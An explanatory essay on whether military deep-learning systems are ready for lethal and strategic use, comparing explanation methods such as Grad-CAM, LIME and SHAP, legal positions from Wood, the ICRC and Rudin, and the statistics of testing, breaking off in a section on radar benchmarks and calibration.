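# How ready military deep learning is for lethal and strategic decisions, and what explanation methods still have to prove

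## What military deep learning does, and what "ready" and "explainable" mean

Military deep learning is the use of many-layered neural networks, trained on data instead of programmed with hand-written rules, in weapons, sensors and command systems. Armed forces use it to find vehicles in drone video, to guide munitions, to sort intercepted messages and to help staff officers plan. The best-known programme is Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to find objects in surveillance imagery. It now supports targeting.

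Deployment readiness means having enough evidence that a system, together with its users and procedures, works acceptably for a stated task in stated conditions. Explanation methods try to show people why a network produced a particular output, and their field is called explainable AI, or XAI. Readiness and explainability matter most for lethal decisions, in which someone selects or attacks a target where people may die, and for strategic decisions, which start, escalate or end a conflict.

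### How a network learns

The basic unit of a network is the artificial neuron. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications* (Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues) describes a neuron as multiplying each input by a number called a weight, adding up the products and passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that lets only positive values through. In symbols, y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ). A deep network stacks many layers of these neurons, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs.

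A network that labels vehicles in photographs takes the brightness values of the pixels as inputs and outputs a score for each label, such as "tank", "lorry" or "bus". At first the weights are random and the scores are useless. The network is trained on many thousands of images that people have labelled by hand. For each image, the training program computes the scores and measures how far they are from the correct label with a single number, the loss L. It then calculates, for each weight w, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and lowers the loss by changing w to w − η(∂L/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. After many rounds, the network labels most of the training images correctly and, if training went well, new images too.

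Nobody gives the network a definition of a turret. Svenmarck and colleagues count this among the main reasons for the success of deep networks, because engineers no longer have to craft the distinguishing features that training now produces. It also creates a problem, because the loss depends only on whether the network's labels are correct. If most of the tanks in the training photographs stood on churned mud, weights that respond to mud may lower the loss about as well as weights that respond to gun barrels.

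Inspecting the network's weights would not settle which of the two had happened, because a single weight, such as 0.037 between two units deep in the network, means nothing alone. Its effect depends on the image and on all the other weights. Svenmarck and colleagues mention a self-driving network with several hundred thousand parameters. Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, writes of networks with tens of millions and calls their workings inherently incomprehensible to humans. That may be a little too strong, since anyone who has the weights can recompute every step of the arithmetic. But they would still lack a description of how the network works that is short enough for a person to grasp and accurate enough to act on.

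### Three uses, and what a mistake costs

"Military AI" covers so many systems that an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. This is the main argument of *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Three uses differ enough that each needs separate evidence.

Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies possible military objects in images, radar, sonar or other sensor data. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile is an example. Its maker, Hanwha Aerospace, has equipped it with a deep-learning algorithm that can lock on to a fixed target in an emergency without the operator. The algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 frames of target imagery. Wood and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed, or under four at 60 frames a second, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon that will probably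 kill the crew of whatever it hits. Running time is a poor measure of training data, because 800,000 well-chosen stills can hold far more variety than nine hours of continuous footage. But there is still reason for doubt, because the number of frames doesn't show how many vehicle types, seasons and backgrounds they contain.

Decision-support systems give commanders or analysts information, rankings or proposed actions and leave the decision to a person. The Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI, adapted a language model to the method Swedish officers use to plan under time pressure and tested it in two studies with 71 participants in total. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *AI can support military planning*, the tool was good at searching and summarising orders, manuals and regulations but poor at reading maps. Many participants felt that checking its answers took too long. In hurried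 planning, an answer that takes too long to check will either delay the plan or go into it unchecked. The studies relied on surveys, observation and focus groups, so they are better evidence of what officers thought of the tool than of whether their plans improved.

Most public examples of AI for strategic advice are simulations. In 2024 a laboratory at China's National Defense University built an AI commander that acts as commander-in-chief in large simulated wars. Later that year the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which does not rule out software that advises the human in control.

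How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on how the output is used. Wood and colleagues observe that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make the same error and differ only in the significance of their output. Even within one task, the two possible errors rarely do equal harm. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an imagined case in which a submarine's camera picks up three vessels and the software cannot tell whether the third is civilian or military. Its top scores for a sample image are 28% for "training ship", a fairly civilian class, and 20% for "patrol boat". The officer could endanger the submarine by wrongly judging the vessel civilian, or endanger civilians by wrongly judging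 it military.

Accuracy alone cannot settle such a case, because the decision also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let p be the probability that the vessel is hostile, M the harm from leaving a hostile vessel alone, and F the harm from attacking a civilian one. Attacking has the lower expected harm only when pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M). This threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.9 if attacking a civilian vessel is nine times worse. The network provides at most an estimate of p, and its raw confidence score may be a poor one. People choose the values of F and M, and the law of armed conflict limits what they may do with the result.

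A staff usually has some chance to catch errors in decision support, though one wrong summary can shape the orders of a whole formation. Strategic errors may be irreversible, and they are very hard to count in advance. Testers can try a tank classifier on ten thousand tanks, but they have no comparable set of nuclear crises with known right answers.

### What a readiness level measures

Defence ministries and space agencies commonly grade technologies by technology readiness level, or TRL. The US Government Accountability Office's *Appendix VIII* describes a scale from 1 to 9. Level 1 is preliminary research on a basic concept, laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4, and at level 9 the technology is part of a product that has operated successfully in its intended environment. The Canadian government's version, ISED's *Technology Readiness Levels*, gives more detail on the upper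 levels. Level 6 is a prototype demonstration in a relevant environment, which may be simulated; level 7 moves the prototype to an operational environment; at level 8 the technology has worked in its final form and "under expected conditions".

This suits an engine or a valve, which stays the same after it passes, but a network may change. The National Academies' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* reprints definitions adapted from a 1995 white paper by NASA's John Mankins. Under these definitions, small fixes after launch stay at level 9, but a real upgrade, such as a new engine for an existing launch vehicle, starts again at the appropriate level. Retraining fits neither description well. The code and the layout of the network can stay identical while every weight changes, and the new version may be better on average but worse at recognising one kind of vehicle that the old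 version recognised. An army that retrains its drone software every week to keep up with enemy camouflage must also test it every week or rely on results for a model it no longer uses.

The other weak point is "expected conditions", because war constantly produces distribution shifts, which are differences between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The doubtful vessel in the submarine scenario turns out to be a whaling ship, a type so rare that HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB suppose the training data contained none. Opponents also cause shifts on purpose. Svenmarck and colleagues give the example of a camouflage pattern on the ground designed to deceive a drone's object detector. A successful demonstration on one training range in summer is therefore weak evidence that a system will work in another country in winter, against opponents who have studied it.

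Performance can also depend on the user. The same detector may work well for a rested analyst with ten minutes per image and badly for a drone pilot with ten seconds. Wood and colleagues argue that legal and ethical judgments also depend on use. Examining a system alone seldom settles whether its use is permissible, because so much depends on the context and limits of that use.

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* acknowledges that information systems sometimes need more precise categories than the basic scale offers. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) proposes a version that grades the data pipeline along with the model and gives the whole system the level of its least mature part. On either scale, a high level records what has already been demonstrated, so a claim of readiness must also specify the model version, the task, where the system will be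 used, and who will use it.

### Ways to explain one label

Suppose the network has labelled a vehicle at the edge of a wood as a tank, with a score of 0.9, and an officer wants to know why. Schraagen adopts a common definition of explainability, a system's ability to give details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. This definition doesn't require the reasons to be the true ones. It leaves out faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determined the output. Researchers disagree about laboratory tests of faithfulness.

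Most explanation methods are post-hoc, which *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) defines as producing explanations for a finished model without altering its internal structure. The most familiar kind is the heat map, which colours the regions of the photograph that contributed most to the "tank" score. One popular method, Grad-CAM, takes the patterns of activity in a late layer of the network, weights each by how strongly the score depends on it, and adds them into a coarse map. Another, RISE, needs no access to the network's internals. It repeatedly hides random parts of the image, records the score each time, and brightens the regions that tend to be visible when the score is high.

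For the vehicle at the edge of the wood, the heat map might highlight the turret. That is somewhat reassuring, but *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation in computer vision, warns that heat maps show which pixels are important without showing which concept the model has learned. The same heat map could come from a network that has learned the shape of turrets or from one that has learned to respond to any dark box on top of a lighter one.

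LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a simple model meant to approximate the network only for images similar to this one photograph. It cuts the photograph into patches, makes many copies with different patches blanked out, and collects the network's score for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores, giving more weight to copies that are more like the original. The officer might read that the barrel added 0.4 to the score, the tracks 0.2 and the tree line 0.1. Oveis, Giusti and colleagues applied LIME to radar images in *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, a setting where a recogniser may often meet vehicle classes absent from its training. Because the blanking is random, two runs on the same photograph can give different weights. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) lists this instability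 among the drawbacks of local approximations, along with computing time that limits their use in real time.

SHAP divides the network's score among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each feature's share is the average change it causes when added to those already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added. For example, if the only features are a barrel and tracks, the network might score "tank" at 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only the barrel visible, 0.3 with only the tracks visible, and 0.9 with both visible. The barrel adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5. The tracks add 0.2 or 0.4, so their share is 0.3. The shares add up to exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9, which is much of SHAP's appeal. But fifty patches have more than a thousand trillion combinations, so software has to approximate the shares.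 Someone must also decide what replaces a hidden feature, and grey pixels, blurred pixels and painted-in forest can each give different shares.

An explanation can also point to the training data. The simplest version shows the officer the training images that most resemble the current one in the network's internal representation. Influence functions estimate how the score would have changed if a given training image had counted for more or less in training. The officer might then find that the most influential images are self-propelled guns mislabelled as tanks, which no heat map would show.

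Researchers use concept methods to try to match a network's internal activity to concepts people can name. A researcher gathers pictures with and without turrets, records the network's internal activity for each, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart using that activity. If the probe succeeds, the network carries information about turrets, but it may not have used that information to label a given picture. Sparse autoencoders instead break the internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and people then look for a name that fits each feature.

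*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to all these methods mainly because they are applied after training. Standard training optimises prediction alone, so nothing ties human-readable variables to the output. A post-hoc method may still find the right explanation, but there is no guarantee that it will. The alternative is a model interpretable by design, in which the explanation is part of the calculation. An old form is the rule list, which might label a vehicle "tank" if it has tracks, a turret and a long gun, and otherwise move to the next rule. Svenmarck and colleagues cite a rule list for stroke risk that performed about as well as other machine-learning methods. Medical records already contain named quantities such as age, however, whereas a photograph contains only pixels, so some network has to find the turret before a rule can mention it. One option for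 images is a prototype network, which learns typical parts of each class during training and scores a new picture by its similarity to them. The officer can then see which stored turret matched which patch of the picture. But the network's measure of similarity is also learned, and people may not share it.

Finally, a language model that accepts images can give written reasons for a label, for example that an object is a tank because it has a tracked chassis, a rotating turret and a long gun. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB sketch a chat assistant of this general kind, which helps an operator identify an eligible target while taking the rules of engagement into account. Written reasons are the easiest explanations to read and perhaps the easiest to trust too much. The model generates them like any other text, and they may not match the computation that produced the label. *Beyond Explainable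 AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a neuroradiology study in which readers took GPT-4's fluent rationales as a sign of competence and so deferred to wrong recommendations.

### The Swedish study of 2019 and its four purposes

Whether any of these methods is good enough depends on its purpose. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, FOI's 2019 study of explanation methods for military deep learning, names four purposes in its abstract. Users need appropriate mental models of the systems they operate. Specialists want to extract knowledge from a system's hidden tactical and strategic behaviour. Armed forces need to ensure that systems obey national and international law. Developers need to find flaws before deployment.

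FOI described the field as "still in its infancy". It judged the techniques of the day useful primarily for debugging, the last of the four purposes, and called for more research on the other three. The study is seven years old and predates the written reasoning of today's language models, so its verdict describes the field as it was then. The four purposes are still useful because an explanation method has to pass a different test for each.

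Debugging tolerates wrong explanations better than the other uses do, because a developer can test an explanation before acting on it. *ATRACT* (2026), on a robotic system for remote casualty triage, reports Grad-CAM maps which showed that for arm injuries the network was responding partly to artefacts in the background. A developer can then crop out the background, run the network again, and retrain it if the test confirms the problem. If the map was misleading, the developer has lost only an afternoon.

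An operator in action does not have an afternoon to spend on an explanation. In the submarine scenario, the heat map draws the officer's attention to the bow of the unknown vessel. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders a dive to avoid a collision. This is an appealing illustration of a user with a good mental model of the machine, but it is hypothetical, partly written by a company that sells sensors, and built around an image chosen for the purpose. The officer, rather than the heat map, also identifies the harpoon. A real test would measure whether officers with heat maps catch more of the network's errors than officers with a zoom button, including when the map points to the wrong place.

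Tactical insight matters most for systems that learn to fight by trial and error in simulation. The German company Helsing has tested software called Centaur, which flew a Gripen fighter against a piloted one with a human supervisor on board. Helsing says Centaur can learn from decades of virtual air combat in 24 hours. Pilots would like to know what it learned. An explanation is useful to them if they can fly the tactic themselves and it works, so this kind of explanation can also be checked against something outside it.

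Legal compliance is harder to check. A reviewer who asks whether a system can distinguish fighters from civilians needs to know what the system responds to. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that contesting a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation, built by a different system with different logic, and not the model itself. That somewhat overstates the problem for debugging, where a rough approximation can still help developers find a real fault. The argument is stronger for legal review, because the reviewer would be certifying the approximation instead of the model.

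FOI has since turned to newer models, with the planning tool and an introduction to networks that combine text, images and sound, which Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI highlights AI's opportunities and challenges* covers. The question about users is also still open elsewhere. *From transparency to trust* (2026) outlines a doctoral project on object detection for defence, including a planned experiment on whether explanations give users well-founded trust or lead them to over-rely on the system when its reliability changes.

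## Whether good test results can make explanation unnecessary

Suppose an army has a network that finds tanks in drone video. Nobody can say how it works, but it has labelled thousands of test images correctly. William Boothby, a former deputy director of Royal Air Force legal services, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether such results are enough to justify using it. He worries that the network may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and that those reasons may later lead to a disastrously wrong answer.

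*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from medicine, a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in some of the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can help predict illness without any information about the lungs. Such a network could pass every test at hospitals that mark their images this way and do badly at one that doesn't.

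*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study by Holland Michel (2020) for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes predictability (a system does what people expect) from understandability (it does so for intelligible reasons). Explaining one of the tank network's outputs means giving the reason it labelled a particular vehicle at the edge of a wood a tank. Predicting its behaviour overall means knowing, for example, that it labels about one tractor in fifty a tank on winter farmland. Someone could know that error rate without being able to explain any single label, and vice versa.

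### Wood's case for predictability

*Explainable AI in the military domain*, by the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024), argues that many people expect too much of explanations. Wood points out that most autonomous weapons now in service contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radio signals typical of radar stations. A close-in weapon system, which shoots down incoming missiles, identifies them mainly by speed and heading. Nobody needs an explanation method to find out why these weapons fire. Other systems, such as AI pilots in dogfights between fighter jets, contain opaque networks but work where mistaken targets are unlikely.

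This part of the argument has become weaker. ARI, an American policy group, argued in April 2026 that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, which engineers can trace after an accident, while learned systems follow rules that nobody wrote. Armed forces also want to use learned systems in cities and ground combat, where far more things can confuse them than in an empty sky. South Korea's Cheongeom missile already carries a deep network. But Wood expected opaque weapons to arrive and has a separate argument about them.

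That argument depends on who would read the explanation, and when. If a weapon operates without supervision, no one can read its explanations during the mission. No one can read them beforehand either, because they vary with the angle, light and temperature at which the weapon will meet each object. A list covering every combination would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out cases that matter. Explanations might help a person who supervises the weapon and can stop it, but a brief one may omit the detail the network gets wrong, and a full one takes time and expertise that a soldier in combat may not have. Wood also fears that armed forces will treat explainability as a formality and then give the system to people who have barely trained with it.

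Wood accepts that explanations help designers and troubleshooters, and FOI likewise judged them useful mainly for debugging. For users, Wood thinks familiarity is more useful. Wood's example is the handler of a military dog, who doesn't have access to the dog's reasons but has trained with it for so long that its behaviour, including its misbehaviour, is rarely a surprise. Wood can also distinguish six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog, one of which means that food is nearby. A written guide to the six would be little use to a stranger, who wouldn't know what "faster than usual" looks like. An animal psychologist might be better than the handler at explaining how dogs behave, but still be worse at predicting what this dog will do.

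The analogy with dog handlers is good evidence that people can predict things they can't explain, but it is less clear that soldiers could get to know a network in the same way. A network may behave differently after retraining, whereas a dog stays the same dog from one week to the next. Handlers also see a dog's mistakes as they happen, while the operator of a drone that explodes on impact may never learn what it hit. But every copy of one model version behaves alike given the same input, so a thousand operators could pool what they learn about it, which handlers of different dogs can't do.

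Wood's other main example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Wood blames a poor interface, bad communication between units and overconfidence in the ship's combat system. The system's workings could in principle be explained, but explaining them would not have addressed those failures. The case shows that transparency isn't enough for safe use, but not that it is unnecessary, since a crew with an opaque system could make all the same mistakes and would have fewer ways to discover them.

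Wood acknowledges that the argument depends on armed forces acting in good faith and setting their systems to avoid wrongful attacks, even if that means missing targets. Wood also excludes systems that keep learning after deployment, which would be much harder to predict.

### What the Red Cross asks for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes a stricter view of autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after activation. In 2021 it called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

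The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases its reasoning on the legal prohibition of weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the object that will trigger it, and probably won't know exactly when or where it will strike. That person must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. A user who cannot "understand, predict or explain" the weapon's output can't make this judgment, and the ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind.

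The wording leaves open whether a user must be able to do all three. If so, the law rules out a network that testers can predict but nobody can explain. If the user only has to foresee the effects well enough to limit them, thorough testing might be enough. The argument about lawful strikes seems to support only this weaker requirement, because it concerns what the weapon will hit, and the weapon's reasons matter only as far as they help predict that. Diplomats may be moving towards the stronger requirement. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) quotes draft text from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that would require effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable".

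The ICRC also doubts that statistics can always give a commander enough foresight. If testers can describe a complex swarm only by probability distributions, the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate its effects. But commanders already rely on probabilities. Artillery shells scatter, and Wood observes that wind can push a bullet off course without anyone concluding that the soldier has lost control of the rifle. The comparison is only partly fair, because shells scatter around a point that the gunner chose, and ballistics work the same way in every country. A classifier's errors can fall on anything in the search area that resembles a target, and they may become more common when the weapon moves from forest to desert. It is therefore better to object to probabilities that testers measured under different conditions than to probabilities in general.

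In practice the two sides agree on much. Wood argues in a 2026 paper that people can control an unsupervised weapon by limiting where, when and against what it operates. One example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it on farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using heavy machinery. The ICRC also wants limits on targets, area and duration. In addition, it would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to places without civilians.

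However, the bulldozer example depends on someone knowing about the bulldozers. With simple sensors, an engineer can work this out, because a bulldozer is also heavy, loud and made of metal. A deep network's blind spots don't follow from its design in this way. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in deserts. A commander can avoid using it in deserts only if someone has discovered the problem, by testing the model there or by finding that it relies on greenery. So explanations may matter even if users need only prediction, because they can show testers where to look.

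### When software recommends the target

The ICRC's paper doesn't cover software that only advises a commander. Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that such advice needs explaining too. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and to take precautions, including verifying the target. Sullivan thinks a recommendation is difficult to verify without knowing what information the software used and how it weighed it.

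This combines a need for evidence about the target with a need for an explanation of the software. If the recommendation comes with a clear drone image, the commander can look for the tank in it, whatever the network responded to. If the software has merged thousands of phone records and movements into a single score, the commander may have only the score to check, and Sullivan's argument is much stronger.

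Good test results are even less able to replace explanation when software weighs harm against military advantage than when it identifies targets. Testers can compare a tank label with the vehicle in the picture, but the military advantage of destroying a bridge depends on what the commander plans to do next. Sullivan cites Germany's position that abstract calculations of military advantage are impossible. If that is right, testers have no correct answers to compare with the software's, so they can't measure how often it gets the balance right.

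### Rudin's alternative

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants developers to build models that people can interpret from the start, instead of trusting an opaque model or explaining it afterwards. The argument is mostly about courts and hospitals, but it applies to any decision that can ruin or end a life.

One argument against post-hoc explanations is that they must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so the original model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which ones.

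This goes a little too far, because a description can be incomplete without being false. "The network ignores everything above the horizon" might be exactly true and very useful without being close to a copy of the network. Rudin's more convincing point is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that depended on race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race.

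A related weakness of heat maps is that they can look nearly identical for very different labels. Rudin shows this with a photograph of a dog, for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" closely resembles the one for "transverse flute". Rudin treats this as a reason for developers to replace the model, while Wood uses the same pair to argue that soldiers should depend less on explanations.

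An interpretable model may be as accurate as the black box it replaces. *Managing Expectations*, Mohan's 2022 brief on military XAI for India's Observer Research Foundation, treats the trade-off between performance and explainability as a central problem of the field. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is unavoidable, and notes that a graph of it from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was not based on any data. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences performed about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more, because it led the team to correct errors in the data.

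These successes involve tables with meaningful columns, whereas a drone camera produces pixels. For images, Rudin points to prototype networks. On tasks such as identifying birds, their developers have made them about as accurate as the ordinary networks they started from. That is encouraging, but identifying a sparrow in a photograph is easier than identifying a camouflaged vehicle in smoke. An interpretable model also needs testing like any other. For example, a rule that labels anything with tracks, a rotating top and a long projection as a tank is easy to understand, but it would also label an excavator as a tank.

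An interpretable model lets its users see which factors it considers and correct for those it leaves out, which a good test score can't do. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. Similarly, an officer who hears that farmers are moving machinery tonight needs to know whether the network's score already reflects such information, and an accuracy figure from last year's trials doesn't show this.

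Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This would probably amount to a ban on black boxes for those decisions, because such proof is very hard to produce. Rudin's milder proposal is to make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Armed forces could do this without publishing anything secret, and they would then have a measurement of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability instead of a general argument about it.

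### How many trials show reliability

If test results are to do the work of explanations, there must be enough of them. Let p be the probability that the network makes an error on any one trial, and assume for now that the trials are independent. The chance of completing n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on p after a perfect test, look for the error rate at which a perfect test would have been only 5% likely:

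(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error.

If one error occurs, the calculation must include the chance of exactly one error as well as the chance of none:

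(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 4.74/n, so the same claim now takes about 4,740 trials. Testers have to choose the number of trials before testing starts. Suppose they plan to stop at 3,000 but continue to 4,740 whenever they see one error. A network with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 then gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to between 7% and 8%.

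A good system can also fail the test, since a network that averages one error in 10,000 trials, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000. Reliability is therefore hard to prove even for an army that has a reliable system.

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set different thresholds for different uses. Under the rule of three, a tenfold stricter limit on the failure rate requires ten times as many trials. Boothby suggests that a decision to use nuclear weapons may require absolute confidence. No number of trials can provide that, because the rule's upper bound on the failure rate, 3/n, never reaches zero.

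### Why the real number may be smaller

The calculation assumes that the images are independent trials, and often they aren't. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 30 video clips of 100 frames each. Neighbouring frames show the same vehicle in the same light, so a network that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. If the network gets either every frame in a clip right or every frame wrong, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. The correct bound is usually somewhere between these figures, but a perfect score can't show where, because testers can't see whether errors cluster when there are no errors.

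The bound also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Retesting a retrained version on the old images doesn't fully restore the bound. Once developers have adjusted the network to correct its errors on those images, a perfect score on them mainly shows that the adjustments worked.

An enemy can make a network fail far more often than it did in testing, because the enemy can change the scenes it has to process. Suppose a certain pattern of tarpaulin always fools the network and appears by chance in one scene out of 10,000. A test of 3,000 random scenes has about a 74% chance of containing no such tarpaulin. In that case, if the network is otherwise faultless, it will get a perfect score, and the testers will correctly conclude that it rarely fails on scenes of that kind. If the enemy then discovers the pattern and puts it on every vehicle, the same network will have a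 100% error rate on those vehicles.

The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of deception and other countermeasures. ARI adds that opponents can tamper with training data. Armed forces can hire people to attack the network before the enemy does, but this reveals only the weaknesses those people find and gives no simple bound on the rest. An accurate explanation could help testers find others. If it showed that the network relied on the texture of a vehicle's surface, testers would know to try covering vehicles with tarpaulins.

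### Why most alarms can be false

Even a well-measured error rate can mislead if targets are rare. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, 100 of which are military targets. Its network detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It therefore flags 95 real targets and 495 of the 9,900 other objects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
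| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct. Yet the network classified 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its makers could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

The 16% depends on how common targets are in the area as well as on the network. On a test range where half the objects are targets, 95% of the same network's flags would be correct. In a district with only 10 targets among 10,000 objects, about 2% would be. The network recognises each kind of object equally well in both places, so this is not distribution shift in the ordinary sense. For 90% of flags to be correct in the original example, the network could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 harmless objects. Testers would need nearly 3,000 independent trials on harmless objects, with no false alarms, to show that error rate.

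A second check can help a great deal. Assume another sensor also passes 95% of targets and 5% of other objects, and its errors are unrelated to the network's. About 90 targets and 25 other objects then pass both checks, which raises the share of correct flags from 16% to 78%. The gain is much smaller if both sensors misidentify the same objects, such as a tractor under a tarpaulin. A heat map comes from the same network that flagged the object, so it shouldn't count as an independent check. It helps only if people can tell the heat maps of false alarms from those of real targets.

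### Which claims testing can settle

Of the three positions, Wood's depends most on evidence that testing can supply. Researchers can test whether trained handlers can predict a system by having them forecast its errors and comparing the forecasts with the results, without examining the network's internal workings. But the argument is then only as strong as the trials, and suitable trials may not exist for a network that changes every week and faces an inventive enemy. The claim that reliability matters more than explanation can't be used to defend a system until someone has shown that the system is reliable.

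Testing can supply part of what the ICRC asks for by showing how often a weapon strikes the wrong kind of object within stated limits of place, time and target. Testing can't replace the legal judgment that the ICRC reserves for people. Sullivan argues that some of those judgments, such as those about military advantage, have no known right answers to test against, and a better score on tank recognition wouldn't weaken that objection.

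Rudin's claim about accuracy can be tested one task at a time by training an interpretable model and an opaque one on the same military images and comparing them in new conditions. If the interpretable model does as well, there is little reason to prefer the opaque one. If it does worse, someone still has to decide how many extra errors are worth accepting for a model whose reasoning people can inspect, because the test measures only the difference in accuracy. People who defend post-hoc explanations also need trials, with enough users and false alarms to give a clear result.

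## Laboratory benchmarks of target recognition

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples on which researchers compare recognition systems under the same rules. Radar has one of the longest-running public benchmarks, a set of vehicle images on which researchers have tested their methods since the 1990s.

Those images come from synthetic aperture radar, or SAR. A moving aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses, records the echoes and combines them into a picture, by day or night and in any weather. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points where metal edges and corners reflect strongly, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulses couldn't reach. If the vehicle turns, different edges and corners reflect strongly, so the same tank can look very different from two directions.

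### How researchers build and score a benchmark

To build a radar benchmark, researchers park known vehicles in the open, fly a radar past them at various angles, and cut a small square image, called a chip, around each vehicle. They train the network on some of the chips, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, warns against dividing chips at random, because two chips of the same tank from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network can score well by memorising.

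Testers usually report accuracy, the share of test chips that receive the right label. Accuracy suits a test in which every chip contains one of the listed vehicles. For a system that searches a landscape, as in the earlier drone example, they report the detection rate (the share of targets it finds) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless objects it flags). If nobody can count the harmless objects, they give the false-alarm rate as the number of false alarms per square kilometre.

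The detection rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold, the score at which the system raises an alarm. Suppose a network with a threshold of 0.9 finds 80 of 100 tanks and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 tractors. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 might raise those numbers to 95 tanks and 80 tractors. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, since software that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

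Calibration concerns the network's confidence. A classifier usually turns its raw scores z into confidences that add up to one, with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). It is well calibrated if, among all the labels it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. To measure this, researchers sort the predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (group's share of predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

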